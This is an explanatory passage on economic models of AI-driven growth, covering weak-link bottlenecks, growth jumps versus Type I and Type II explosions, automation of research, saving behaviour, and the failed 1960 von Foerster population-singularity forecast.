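Machines that do most but not all work may change growth very little. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Deciding is a weak link, meaning an essential task that improves slowly and so limits how much progress on other tasks can raise output.

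Jones and Tonetti calculate how much a weak link matters. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of spending, and machines become infinitely productive at them. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of US output. With σ at one half the exponent is 1, so infinitely cheap software makes the economy about 2 percent richer. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is below 1 percent. Either way it is a one-time level gain.

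A larger group of tasks gives a larger gain, but the gain still happens only once. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive labour to be a third of GDP. Making this labour infinitely productive raises output by about 19 percent if σ is 0.3 and by 50 percent if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.75, output more than triples.

These figures hold all other work constant. But workers and equipment replaced by software or AI could move to the remaining tasks. If they were as productive there as the people already doing those tasks, the amount of such work done would rise by half in the cognitive example, and the total gain would be about 78 percent instead of 19. Few accountants could quickly become as good as existing electricians, so the true figure is probably between the two, and closer to 19 percent at first.

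Erdil and Besiroglu let inputs move between tasks, and they automate far more of the tasks. In their example, machines do 90 percent of tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, and output rises 100-fold. A factor of ten comes from removing bottlenecks, and another factor of ten from moving all workers and equipment to the remaining tenth of tasks. The example assumes that machines are infinitely productive, which they warn exaggerates the gain. If AI only added nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

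A one-time 100-fold increase in the level of output would look like a lasting jump in the growth rate for a long time. At 30 percent a year, output takes more than 17 years to grow that much. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this because they want to know whether growth will be explosive at any time, so their test requires only one year above the 30 percent threshold. A definition that requires a lasting break from the Kaldor facts must also specify a minimum duration.

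The right duration depends on the threshold. Suppose the 78 percent gain from cognitive automation arrives over ten years, on top of ordinary growth of 2 percent. Growth is then about 8 percent for a decade, which is high enough for most of the converted range in the table, before it falls back to 2 percent. A threshold of 6 percent has to hold for well over ten years to exclude this case. A threshold of 30 percent can use a shorter window, because five years at that rate multiply output by 3.7, about twice what this level gain could produce. No window of practical length can exclude a 100-fold gain, but a gain that large would deserve to count as transformative even if growth later slowed.

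### Rebounds and catch-up growth

An economy that collapses can grow very fast while it recovers. If output falls from 100 to 75 and returns to 100 the next year, growth in the second year is 33 percent, although nobody is better off than before the collapse. Erdil and Besiroglu's baseline solves this problem because output in that year would have to exceed 130 to qualify. The correction matters even more for a threshold of 5 or 6 percent, which an ordinary recovery from a deep recession can reach. Averaging growth from one peak to the next has a similar effect.

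Catch-up growth is fast growth in a poorer country that adopts technology and methods already in use elsewhere. Latham-Proença cites World Bank figures showing that output per person grew by about 5.3 percent a year in China and 1.9 percent in the United States from 2016 to 2024. China's rate nearly reached the bottom of the converted range without any new technology comparable to transformative AI. A definition that uses national output should therefore apply only to countries at the technological frontier, where catch-up growth isn't possible.

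Measuring world output reduces the problem but does not remove it. Davidson notes that world growth rose between 1900 and 1960 because of catch-up growth, while growth per person in the leading countries stayed roughly constant. World growth would also rise late if AI spread slowly. Latham-Proença assumes that poorer countries adopt automation about ten years after the leaders, because their workers cost less and machines are harder to finance and run there. If countries with half of the world's output grew at 30 percent and the rest at 3 percent, world growth would be 16.5 percent. The leading countries would have passed Davidson's rate, but world growth would still be below Cotra's range.

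### How quickly weak links could disappear

Jones and Tonetti combine weak links with machines that may eventually do everything. Production in their model requires a fixed set of tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. Within each task, machines and workers are perfect substitutes, and firms switch to machines as soon as machines are cheaper. New ideas improve machines quickly and workers slowly. Automation raises output, and because part of output goes to research, higher output leads to more research and further automation.

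To set the model's parameters, Jones and Tonetti needed a history of automation, which no statistical agency publishes. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in several parts of the US economy and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. For private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Together with official data on output and incomes, these estimates imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

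Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6 points shrink to 0.1.

Their baseline continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. The baseline still leads to a growth jump, with a long-run rate of 19 percent a year, nearly ten times today's, but the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly.

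The 19 percent is also fragile. It comes from the formula

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself through ideas and automation. Population grows by 1 percent and Φ is 0.95. If Φ were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent. At 1 or above there is no constant rate to settle at, and growth accelerates without limit. By Jones and Tonetti's own approximation, Φ reaches 1 when machines take over about 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, barely more than the 1.7 percent they measured. The data therefore cannot show whether the long-run outcome is a jump or an explosion.

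The baseline assumes that the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Jones and Tonetti also try two other versions, in which growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent if people always keep 3 percent of tasks, and explodes if machines take over every task. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so on this calibration economists could not tell from decades of growth statistics whether an economy was heading for a jump, an explosion or stagnation.

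In their fastest calibration, machines throughout the economy improve relative to workers as quickly as they have in the computer industry, by 9.5 points a year instead of 3.6. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent by 2040. In the equations, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Growth on this path enters the converted range for output per worker by 2030 but is still far below Cotra's range in 2040.

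Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and its estimates have changed between versions. The January 2026 version put output in 2060 at 19 percent above the constant-growth path, and the March version put it at 13 percent. In Jones's May 2026 slides, the fastest path reaches 13 percent growth instead of 9.6 percent. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reaches the conclusion stated in its title and adds slow organisational and political change to the list of weak links.

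Critics reply that the assumed pace of automation is too slow. The blogger Bayesian Investor wrote in July 2026 that he expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, more than twice Jones's fastest path. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of task instead of one. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused patient at night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and general-purpose robots to arrive at around the same time. Other weak links, such as energy, would remain, but the low elasticity would no longer tie growth to human labour.

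*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises the structure of the model in the January version. New ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas firms would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. The model also has no separate process by which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. The post concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build, and it offers no alternative growth path.

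The critics are right that a historical average cannot rule out faster automation, and the pace matters a lot in the model itself. But Bayesian Investor's date depends on robots that can do general physical work by about 2030, and most of the evidence for this comes from cognitive tasks. Latham-Proença, who is sympathetic to a fast takeoff, allows 15 years for it, because power supply, factories, logistics and regulation change more slowly than software. Growth in Latham-Proença's model also depends heavily on automating the last tasks. It reaches 18 percent if machines take over all the work that people now do, 12.1 percent if they take over three-quarters of it and 7.7 percent if half. The two lower rates assume that tasks replace each other more easily than Jones and Tonetti think they do, so they are high estimates for partial automation.

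### Earlier jumps in growth

The economist Robin Hanson sees economic history as a series of jumps in the growth rate. In a 2000 paper, he divides it into periods of hunting, farming and industry, each with a roughly constant growth rate much higher than the one before. On this view, AI could begin another such period. Erdil and Besiroglu report that in Hanson's 2001 model of an economy with intelligent machines, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to around 40 percent, which would double output about every two years.

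A tenfold jump in the growth rate has some historical support. Davidson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 3,000 years ten thousand years ago and doubles about every 30 years now, which makes growth about a hundred times faster. The support is weaker in percentage points, because all the acceleration of the past ten thousand years added about 3 points to a growth rate that began near zero, while a move from 3 percent to 30 would add 27.

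Whether to expect another increase in growth also depends on what caused the earlier ones. Davidson places Hanson's account among theories in which a one-off structural change raised growth around the time of the Industrial Revolution, such as a shift to production methods that needed less land. These theories give less reason to expect AI to raise growth again, since the change they describe has already happened. Davidson puts more weight on a gradual acceleration, in which larger populations produced more ideas and more ideas supported larger populations. The data for early periods are too uncertain to decide between the two explanations. Growth may have risen fairly smoothly over ten thousand years, or it may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE until 1500 CE and then jumped.

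## Growth that keeps accelerating, and output that becomes infinite at a date

In a growth explosion, the growth rate keeps rising without limit, whereas a growth jump ends at a new constant rate. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) introduced the labels Type I, for explosions in which output stays finite at every date, and Type II, for those in which output becomes infinite at a definite date (a finite-time singularity).

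Automating the production of goods leads to the first type, and automating research as well can lead to the second. The two labels describe the long-run behaviour of the equations and are a poor guide to how fast an economy will grow in any particular decade.

### Automating all production

Suppose that machines can do all the work of producing goods while people still do the research. With fixed technology, output then grows at the constant rate sq − d, as in the earlier model of growth driven by capital alone (s is the share of output invested, q the yearly output of one unit of capital, and d the depreciation rate). If better technology also raises q by a fixed percentage g each year, output grows both because there are more machines and because each machine produces more:

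growth rate = g + sq − d

This is the first of four examples that Aghion and colleagues give. Suppose the economy invests a quarter of its output, 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, and a dollar of capital initially produces 40 cents of output a year. If q rises by 2 percent a year, growth is 7 percent at first. It reaches 17 percent after 35 years, when q has doubled, and 37 percent after 70 years, when q has doubled again. By then output is roughly half a million times its starting level, whereas 70 years of growth at 2 percent would have multiplied it by four.

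Growth in this example takes about 60 years to reach the 30 percent a year that Davidson calls explosive, and in other cases it can take far longer. Philip Trammell, who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal in 2023, points out that a Type I explosion doesn't need steady technological progress. If the number of researchers is constant and new ideas keep getting harder to find, technology still keeps improving, though ever more slowly. So q and the growth rate both eventually pass any level.

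In the standard research equation, β measures how much harder ideas become to find and λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, the economy-wide estimate of one-third for λ/β means that β is 3. With the same starting values as before, q then takes about 117 years to double instead of 35, and growth is 15 percent at that point. The next doubling takes more than 900 years, after which growth is 35 percent, but this path still meets the definition of a Type I explosion.

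### Growth that rises with the level of output

In the example with steady progress, growth rises as time passes, whatever level output has reached. A Type II explosion needs growth to rise with the level itself, and by enough. Suppose that the growth rate is proportional to Y^p, where Y is output and p is positive, and that growth starts at a rate g₀. Output then becomes infinite after

1 / (p × g₀) years

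As output Y grows, the quantity Y^(−p) shrinks at a percentage rate equal to p times the growth rate of output. This rate is inversely proportional to Y^(−p), so Y^(−p) falls by the same absolute amount every year. It therefore reaches zero at a definite date, and it can only be zero if Y is infinite.

Output becomes infinite after 100 years if p is 0.5 and initial growth is 2 percent, and after 10 years if p is 2 and initial growth is 5 percent. In the 100-year case, output takes 29 years to double, then 21 years, then 15. Each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 100 years.

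For a singularity to occur, the growth rate has to rise quickly enough with the level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI systems that help to build their successors, shows that growth accelerates forever without a singularity if its rate is proportional to the logarithm of the level, but that any positive power of the level, however small, is enough to produce one.

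The following table compares the first Type I example with the 100-year Type II example.

| Years after the start | Growth, Type I example | Growth, Type II example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 percent | 2 percent |
| 35 | 17 percent | 3 percent |
| 70 | 37 percent | 7 percent |
| 90 | 56 percent | 20 percent |
| 99 | 68 percent | 200 percent |
| 100 | 69 percent | infinite |

The Type I economy grows faster for almost 97 of the 100 years. Growth in the Type II economy passes 30 percent only about seven years before the singularity, and output is by then about 225 times its starting level. In the ten-year case, growth passes 30 percent after a little more than eight years, when output has risen only about two and a half times. So a definition of transformative AI that required a Type II explosion would not reliably identify the larger or the earlier change.

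A few years of rising growth are also not enough to identify the type. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an example in which a measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the monthly rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points each month, the measure stays finite at every date, even though the first three months look like the start of a singularity.

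### Automating research

In the first Type I example, technology improves by 2 percent a year however rich the economy becomes. If machines do the research, the rate depends on how rich the economy is, because a richer economy can build more of these machines. The technology they discover then makes the economy richer still.

Aghion and colleagues isolate this feedback in their second example by leaving the production of goods entirely to people. Output is A × L, where A is technology and L is a fixed number of workers. Machines do all the research, so with λ at 1 the growth rate of technology is proportional to

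K × A^(−β)

where K is the capital stock. Higher output pays for more capital. If capital kept pace with technology, the growth rate would be proportional to A^(1−β). This is a positive power whenever β is below 1, and the result is a Type II explosion. With β at one half and initial growth of 2 percent, it would take 100 years, as in the table. Capital actually falls behind because technology is accelerating, which delays the singularity. But Aghion and colleagues prove that growth still rises at least as fast as A to half that power, which is enough to produce one.

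If β is above 1, as the estimate for the whole economy implies, growth slows down instead. Whether AI would change that depends on why ideas get harder to find. One reason is the burden of knowledge: people must learn ever more before they can contribute anything new. An AI system that can absorb much more knowledge might escape this burden. Another reason is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing out a pond and note that replacing the fishermen "would not change what is in the pond", so AI might not help if this is why ideas get harder to find.

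If the estimate is right and continues to hold, automating research alone is therefore unlikely to cause an explosion across the whole economy. But Trammell points out that automating production as well removes the condition on β, and says this "could have been the paper's headline result", though the authors never quite state it. When machines produce goods, including more machines, the capital stock can grow exponentially even while technology stands still. Research input then grows exponentially too, which is enough to keep technology improving however hard ideas become to find. Every improvement makes capital grow faster, which speeds up research again.

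For example, suppose β is 3, machines do all production and all research, and nothing wears out. An economy in which technology initially grows by 2 percent a year, capital by 8 percent and output by 10 percent would reach a singularity in 50 years. After 40 years, output would be growing by 50 percent a year, compared with 20 percent if technology had kept improving at 2 percent a year.

### Partial automation

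In their third example, Aghion and colleagues show that a Type II explosion may not require full automation. They use Cobb–Douglas equations, in which the elasticity of substitution is one, for both production and research. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do, and b the share of research tasks. Let v be the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in technology directly raises output. With a constant number of people, output becomes infinite at a finite date if

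v/(1 − a) × b/β > 1

Each term describes one step of the feedback. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by v percent. Some of the extra output becomes capital, which produces more output, and so on, until output and capital have both risen by v/(1 − a) percent. Capital does a share b of research, so research input rises by b times that amount. Each 1 percent increase in research input eventually raises technology by 1/β percent. If the product of v/(1 − a), b and 1/β exceeds 1, a 1 percent improvement in technology leads to a further improvement of more than 1 percent.

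If v is 1 and machines do the same share of tasks in production and research, that share has to exceed β/(1 + β) for an explosion. The threshold is a third of tasks when β is one half, half when β is 1, and three-quarters when β is 3. If machines do only a third of production tasks and β is 3, the product is one half even when research is fully automated, so there is no explosion.

When people do the research and technology improves at a steady rate, a fixed supply of land with a constant share of income turns a Type I explosion into a growth jump. But if research is automated, land receives 5 percent of income and machines do everything else, a is 0.95. The product in the formula is then about 6.7 even with β at 3, so output in the equations still becomes infinite at a date.

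The proof published in 2019 contains an error in the chain of inequalities it uses to show that the growth rate rises with a power of the level. In the copy on Charles Jones's website, a note beside the chain reads "This last step is wrong" and credits Trammell with finding the mistake and supplying a correct proof. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents a shorter proof by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. He writes that he had long suspected a cleaner proof existed and had used the problem to test AI models.

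The shorter proof replaces K with K^(1−a) and A with A^β. This removes the diminishing returns from each equation, so that, apart from depreciation, the yearly increase in each new variable is a power of the other. Multiplying the two powers gives the product in the condition above. Combining the equations gives one for technology alone, in which the yearly increase rises more than proportionally with the level of technology exactly when the product exceeds 1. Depreciation doesn't change this threshold, because it rises only in proportion to capital, and investment eventually outgrows it. The original conclusion was therefore correct.

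The assumed elasticity of substitution is a more serious limitation. If the elasticity is one, a and b stay fixed however plentiful machines become, but if it is below one, the machines' share shrinks as they multiply and the feedback fades. Aghion and colleagues find that an explosion in that case requires machines to do every task. As long as ideas are getting harder to find, a one-time rise in the share of research that machines do raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

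Continuing automation has a stronger effect because it concentrates researchers on ever fewer tasks. Suppose the elasticity is one half and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining research tasks every year. The same number of researchers then contributes about 2 percent more each year. With β at 3, technology grows by two-thirds of a percent a year, even without population growth. Because this rate is constant, research can approach full automation without causing an explosion.

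A singularity with partial automation therefore depends on tasks replacing each other much more easily than they do at Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3.

### Feedback between hardware, software and the rest of the economy

A single value of β for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of fields in which progress and automation in one field make research in others more productive. It defines explosive growth as any growth faster than exponential, so its thresholds are for accelerating growth, not for growth of 30 percent a year.

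Two feedback loops work against diminishing returns in their model. The technological loop runs between fields of research, for example when better chips speed up research on software. The economic loop runs through output, because a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough. The thresholds they report are low:

- 20 percent automation, if machines take over tasks only in hardware research
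- 17 percent, if they take over tasks in both hardware and software research
- 13 percent, if automation is spread across the whole economy

Simple arithmetic gives the same figures. Suppose machines do a share f of the tasks in hardware research, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution is one. Hardware that is 1 percent better gives researchers 1 percent more computing for the same money, so research input rises by f percent. The ratio λ/β is the percentage by which a technology eventually improves if research input rises permanently by 1 percent. Trammell and Korinek calculate a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors, so the 1 percent improvement leads to a further improvement of 5f percent. If f is above 20 percent, each improvement leads to a larger one.

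Software adds to this because more efficient programs get more work out of the same chips. If the ratio for software is 1, the low end of the range Trammell and Korinek calculate, the combined effect is 6f, which exceeds 1 only if f is above one-sixth, or about 17 percent.

For automation of the whole economy, suppose machines also take over a share f of the work that people do in production and in all other research. Let the ratio for other technology be one-third, and let existing equipment receive a third of income. The condition becomes

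f × (6 + (0.5 + 6f)/(1 − f)) > 1

The 6 again represents the technological loop through hardware and software. The fraction represents the economic loop, in which extra output pays for more computing. In the fraction, 0.5 comes from better technology outside computing, 6f comes from better computers used in production, and dividing by 1 − f accounts for reinvestment. At the threshold of just over 13 percent, the technological loop supplies about four-fifths of the feedback.

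The thresholds are so low mainly because the ratio for semiconductors is 5, and Trammell and Korinek warn that this figure leaves out contributions from other fields. If half of the progress in hardware came from advances elsewhere, the ratio would be 2.5 and the threshold for hardware alone would double to 40 percent. The calculation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between research tasks. If the tasks are gross complements, partial automation may accelerate growth for a time but cannot keep it accelerating in the long run.

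Passing a threshold also doesn't mean that an explosion is near. Erdil and Besiroglu expected the cost of hardware to halve about every two and a half years, so computing per dollar would grow by about 28 percent a year. Starting from that rate, with λ at 1, β at 0.2 and the rest of research input constant, the date formula gives a hardware singularity after 72 years if machines do 25 percent of hardware research, and after four and a half years if they do all of it. Using such a threshold to forecast growth therefore requires knowing how far past it the economy is.

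### Tasks that are hard to improve

Explosive growth in computing need not produce explosive growth in output. In the fourth example from Aghion and colleagues, an AI system improves its own ability at cognitive tasks. The growth rate of this ability rises with a power of its level, so in the equations the ability becomes infinite at a finite date. Output would become infinite too if the economy could do without physical tasks, but these are essential, so the direct effect on output may be modest.

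The AI system could also affect output by finding better ways to do physical work. In the authors' equation, productivity at physical tasks grows faster the greater the system's cognitive ability, and output explodes as well. They add that the equation may be wrong, since natural laws could limit physical productivity. Since the Second World War, computers have become about 100 billion times as fast, while power plants, which are subject to thermodynamic limits, have become only modestly more efficient. Economic growth did not accelerate over the same period.

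This bottleneck is less restrictive than one caused by tasks that only people can do, because accumulating capital doesn't relieve a shortage of people. If machines can perform a task but are not getting better at it, the economy can still build more of them. Aghion and colleagues note that output may then remain proportional to capital, and that growth could keep accelerating if machines improved even somewhat at the hardest tasks. Slow progress at some tasks can therefore rule out a Type II explosion while still allowing a Type I explosion or fast, steady growth.

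In one of the paper's simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, until they do almost everything. Growth nevertheless settles at a constant rate, and the capital share rises only to about a third, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. Trammell calls this arguably the most reasonable simple account of automation so far, and a powerful argument that AI will continue this pattern for the foreseeable future. It is weaker evidence about what happens once machines can do every task, because growth in the model stays steady only if some tasks are always left to people.

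### The time each round of research takes

In the equations for a Type II explosion, each improvement immediately speeds up the next. Real research happens in rounds. For example, researchers design a chip, build it and use it to design another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that whether a singularity is possible depends on this difference.

If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is also finite, however large the improvements are. A singularity requires rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited time. For example, if the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds take four years in total. But if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a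 third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total time has no limit and there is no singularity.

When each round has a minimum length, growth can still accelerate without bound (a Type I explosion) if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the one before. If the percentage gain stays the same, growth settles at a constant rate, which could be very high.

According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is highly unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. Improving the software that surrounds an AI model can take seconds, and designing a better way to train models takes months, but developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making process takes decades. The hardware singularity calculated above would arrive after four and a half years, before a single round of chip-process development had finished. Faster machine researchers could shorten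 such rounds, but building factories and running experiments would still take some time. This objection applies to output becoming infinite on a Type II path, and leaves open how high growth could go before then.

### Incentives to innovate

Fast innovation could also reduce the reward for innovating. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues model innovation in two stages. First, a new general technology emerges, a step that AI can speed up. People then have to invent a product that uses the technology. The successful inventor earns monopoly profits until the next product replaces theirs.

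Suppose each of the two stages takes ten years, so a new product arrives every 20 years. If AI cuts the first stage to one year and the second still takes ten, products arrive every 11 years and growth is much faster. But each product now has less time to earn profits before a rival can replace it, so firms hire fewer researchers and the second stage takes longer. If the second stage takes more than 19 years, growth is slower than before AI. In the limit, where the first stage takes no time, human research falls to zero and growth stops.

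The paper mentions two ways this result could fail. If machines can also do the second stage, research no longer depends on people and growth can again become explosive. And if speeding up the first stage costs money, firms will stop paying for it once nobody is turning the results into products, so AI will not reach the speed that stops growth. The argument therefore applies mainly to a period in which machines do part of the research and people must finish it. It also concerns research for private profit, but governments could pay for the second stage directly.

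### Saving

All these calculations assume that the economy invests a fixed share of its output. Seth Benzell, the other economist who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal, objects that neither of the usual models of saving supports this assumption. In models Benzell developed with colleagues, people save from their wages when young and spend their savings in retirement. Automation moves income from young workers to retired owners of capital, so saving falls, in some cases so far that later generations are poorer than they would have been without the technology.

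An extreme case shows how this could prevent an explosion. Suppose that machines are perfect substitutes for workers, that wages stay constant, and that nobody leaves an inheritance. The capital stock then cannot exceed what the current generation of workers has saved from its wages. It stops growing, even if each machine produces more every year, and in the long run output grows only as fast as technology.

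Trammell and Korinek argue that saving cannot normally fall fast enough to stop an explosion, because the return on capital keeps rising. For a household that plans far ahead, the growth formula from Korinek and Suh's model gives the growth rate of consumption:

(q − impatience − d) / η

where η is again the strength of the preference for steady consumption. If q rises without limit and η is constant, planned consumption growth also rises without limit, and only accelerating output can supply it. The exception is an η that itself rises fast enough as people become richer. Suppose impatience is 4 percent a year and depreciation is 5 percent. Holding consumption growth at 7 percent then requires η to be about 4 when q is 0.4, 10 when q is 0.8 and 22 when q is 1.6.

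This argument doesn't fully answer Benzell, because it relies on investors who plan indefinitely ahead. Retired people who intend to spend everything will not keep reinvesting, however high the return. But Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income now save a larger share of their income than people who live mainly on wages, so moving income towards capital could just as well raise total saving. An explosion also doesn't require everyone to save. If some families, firms or funds keep reinvesting most of their returns, their capital will grow faster than other people's and eventually make up nearly all of the total. A government could still prevent this by taxing the returns and spending the money on consumption.

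## Why a singularity need only be approximated for a while

Output cannot become infinite, so no economy will complete a Type II growth explosion, and a definition based on a literal reading of the equations would never apply. Trammell and Korinek answer this objection in the working-paper version of their review, first released in 2020. They accept that basic physics rules out infinite output, but point out that it also rules out endless exponential growth. They consider the relevant possibility to be that AI leads to growth that resembles one of these mathematical benchmarks for some time, until production runs into a limit, such as land or energy, that has not held growth back recently.

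Economists describe two centuries of growth in rich countries as exponential, although no exponential can continue for ever. Energy use is now less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If it grew by 2 percent a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 430 years, and at 30 percent a year it would do so in about 32. Output could grow for longer if each unit of it needed less energy, but the exponential description would still fail eventually. That description is useful because it has held for a long time. A singularity can likewise be a useful description of accelerating growth if the growth rate rises far enough before the resemblance ends.

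### A hyperbola that stops early

In the simplest finite-time singularity, the growth rate is proportional to output. Growth over the past year then equals 1 divided by the number of years left until the singularity. Each time output doubles, the growth rate doubles and the remaining time halves.

| Time left | Growth over the past year | Output, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5 percent | 1 |
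| 10 years | 10 percent | 2 times |
| 5 years | 20 percent | 4 times |
| 3.3 years | 30 percent | 6 times |
| 1 year | 100 percent | 20 times |
| A day and a half | 25,000 percent | 5,000 times |

If a limit stops the acceleration 3.3 years before the singularity, output has risen only sixfold, yet growth has reached the 30 percent that Davidson calls explosive. Over the last five years it has averaged 20 percent, the bottom of Cotra's range. A sixfold rise takes about 90 years at 2 percent growth, but here it takes less than 17. In *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, Rinehart (2024) quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who notes that 90 years of progress once took people from covered wagons to rocket ships.

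The break is a growth jump if growth stays near 30 percent after the acceleration stops, and a sixfold level gain if growth falls back to 2 percent.

An earlier limit allows less acceleration. If growth starts at 5 percent and rises in proportion to output, it reaches only 10 percent by the time output has doubled. How much output has to increase also depends on how strongly growth responds to it. If the growth rate rises with the square root of output, output has to increase 36-fold before growth goes from 5 to 30 percent. A limit that permitted only a tenfold increase would then keep growth from rising above about 16 percent.

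### The forecast for 13 November 2026

World population followed a path of this kind for centuries and then left it. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a curve in *Science* fitted to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their best fit was almost exactly the hyperbola in the table, with population equal to roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left before a singularity in late 2026.

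The precise date, Friday 13 November, was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The date has passed, and although the margin runs until 2032, even a singularity that late would require more than 30 billion people today. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the actual population at about 8.3 billion, a level the formula predicted for 2004.

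The curve fitted the past well, with a typical error of about 7 percent, and it kept doing well for a generation after publication. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections were relatively accurate through the 1980s and began to falter around 1993. Willms finds in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was slightly ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday. Population then quickly fell behind. The formula implied more than 25 billion people by 2020, according to the *Science* news report quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026).

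Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as von Foerster's paper came out. Cohen attributes this to people choosing to have fewer children, which von Foerster's equation did not allow for. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960.

So population did not leave the curve because food, land or energy ran out. Demographers at the time objected that population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. They were right that the equation had to fail, but under the formula doubling takes half the remaining time, so their limit would have mattered only in the last year and a half before the singularity. Population left the curve some thirty years before that, for a different reason.

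The economist Javier Birchenall, also quoted by Slashdot, calls the episode a cautionary tale about extrapolating from exceptional circumstances. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replies that von Foerster never expected the singularity. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says von Foerster wanted people to control population growth before finite resources limited it. Von Foerster's paper includes a calculation that holding population constant would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

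The episode partly supports Trammell and Korinek's argument, because a curve with an absurd endpoint described an enormous real change for most of two thousand years. It also weakens a common extension of that argument, that an acceleration will last a long time because physical limits are distant. An acceleration can end whenever any of the steps driving it stops working.

### Population, ideas and world output

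The economist Michael Kremer set out those steps in a 1993 paper on population and technology since one million BC. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, explains that Kremer adapted a 1988 model by Ronald Lee, in which natural resources are fixed while population and technology affect each other.

A larger population contains more inventors, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves faster as population rises. Better technology in turn produces more food, families raise more children, and population grows until income per person is back near subsistence. If land receives a third of income, technology that is 1 percent better eventually supports 3 percent more people. (The land-share multiplier works the same way with machines in place of people.) When the growth rate of technology is proportional to population,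 and population follows technology, the growth rate of population is also proportional to population, which produces the hyperbola.

The feedback from ideas to population ended in the demographic transition, when incomes rose far enough that families stopped using extra income to have more children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this transition and growth theory can together explain both the acceleration of world output over 10,000 years and the constant growth of output per person in leading countries over the last 150. Trammell and Korinek note that Kremer's equations have the same form as theirs for full automation, with labour in place of capital. Machines that could do all human work would therefore restore the feedback, because their owners could use extra output to build more of them.

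Roodman tested the pattern on world output instead of population, using estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE. In Roodman's model, the growth rate has a part that rises with a power of output, a constant part and a random part. The random part matters because history could have gone differently if, for example, an epidemic had delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Earlier studies had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data, apparently without calculating standard errors.

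Roodman estimates the power at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a doubling of output raises this part of growth by almost half. The model fits the past closely, and most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what it would have predicted from earlier data. Projected forward from 2019, it implies that an explosion is practically certain, with 2047 as the median year.

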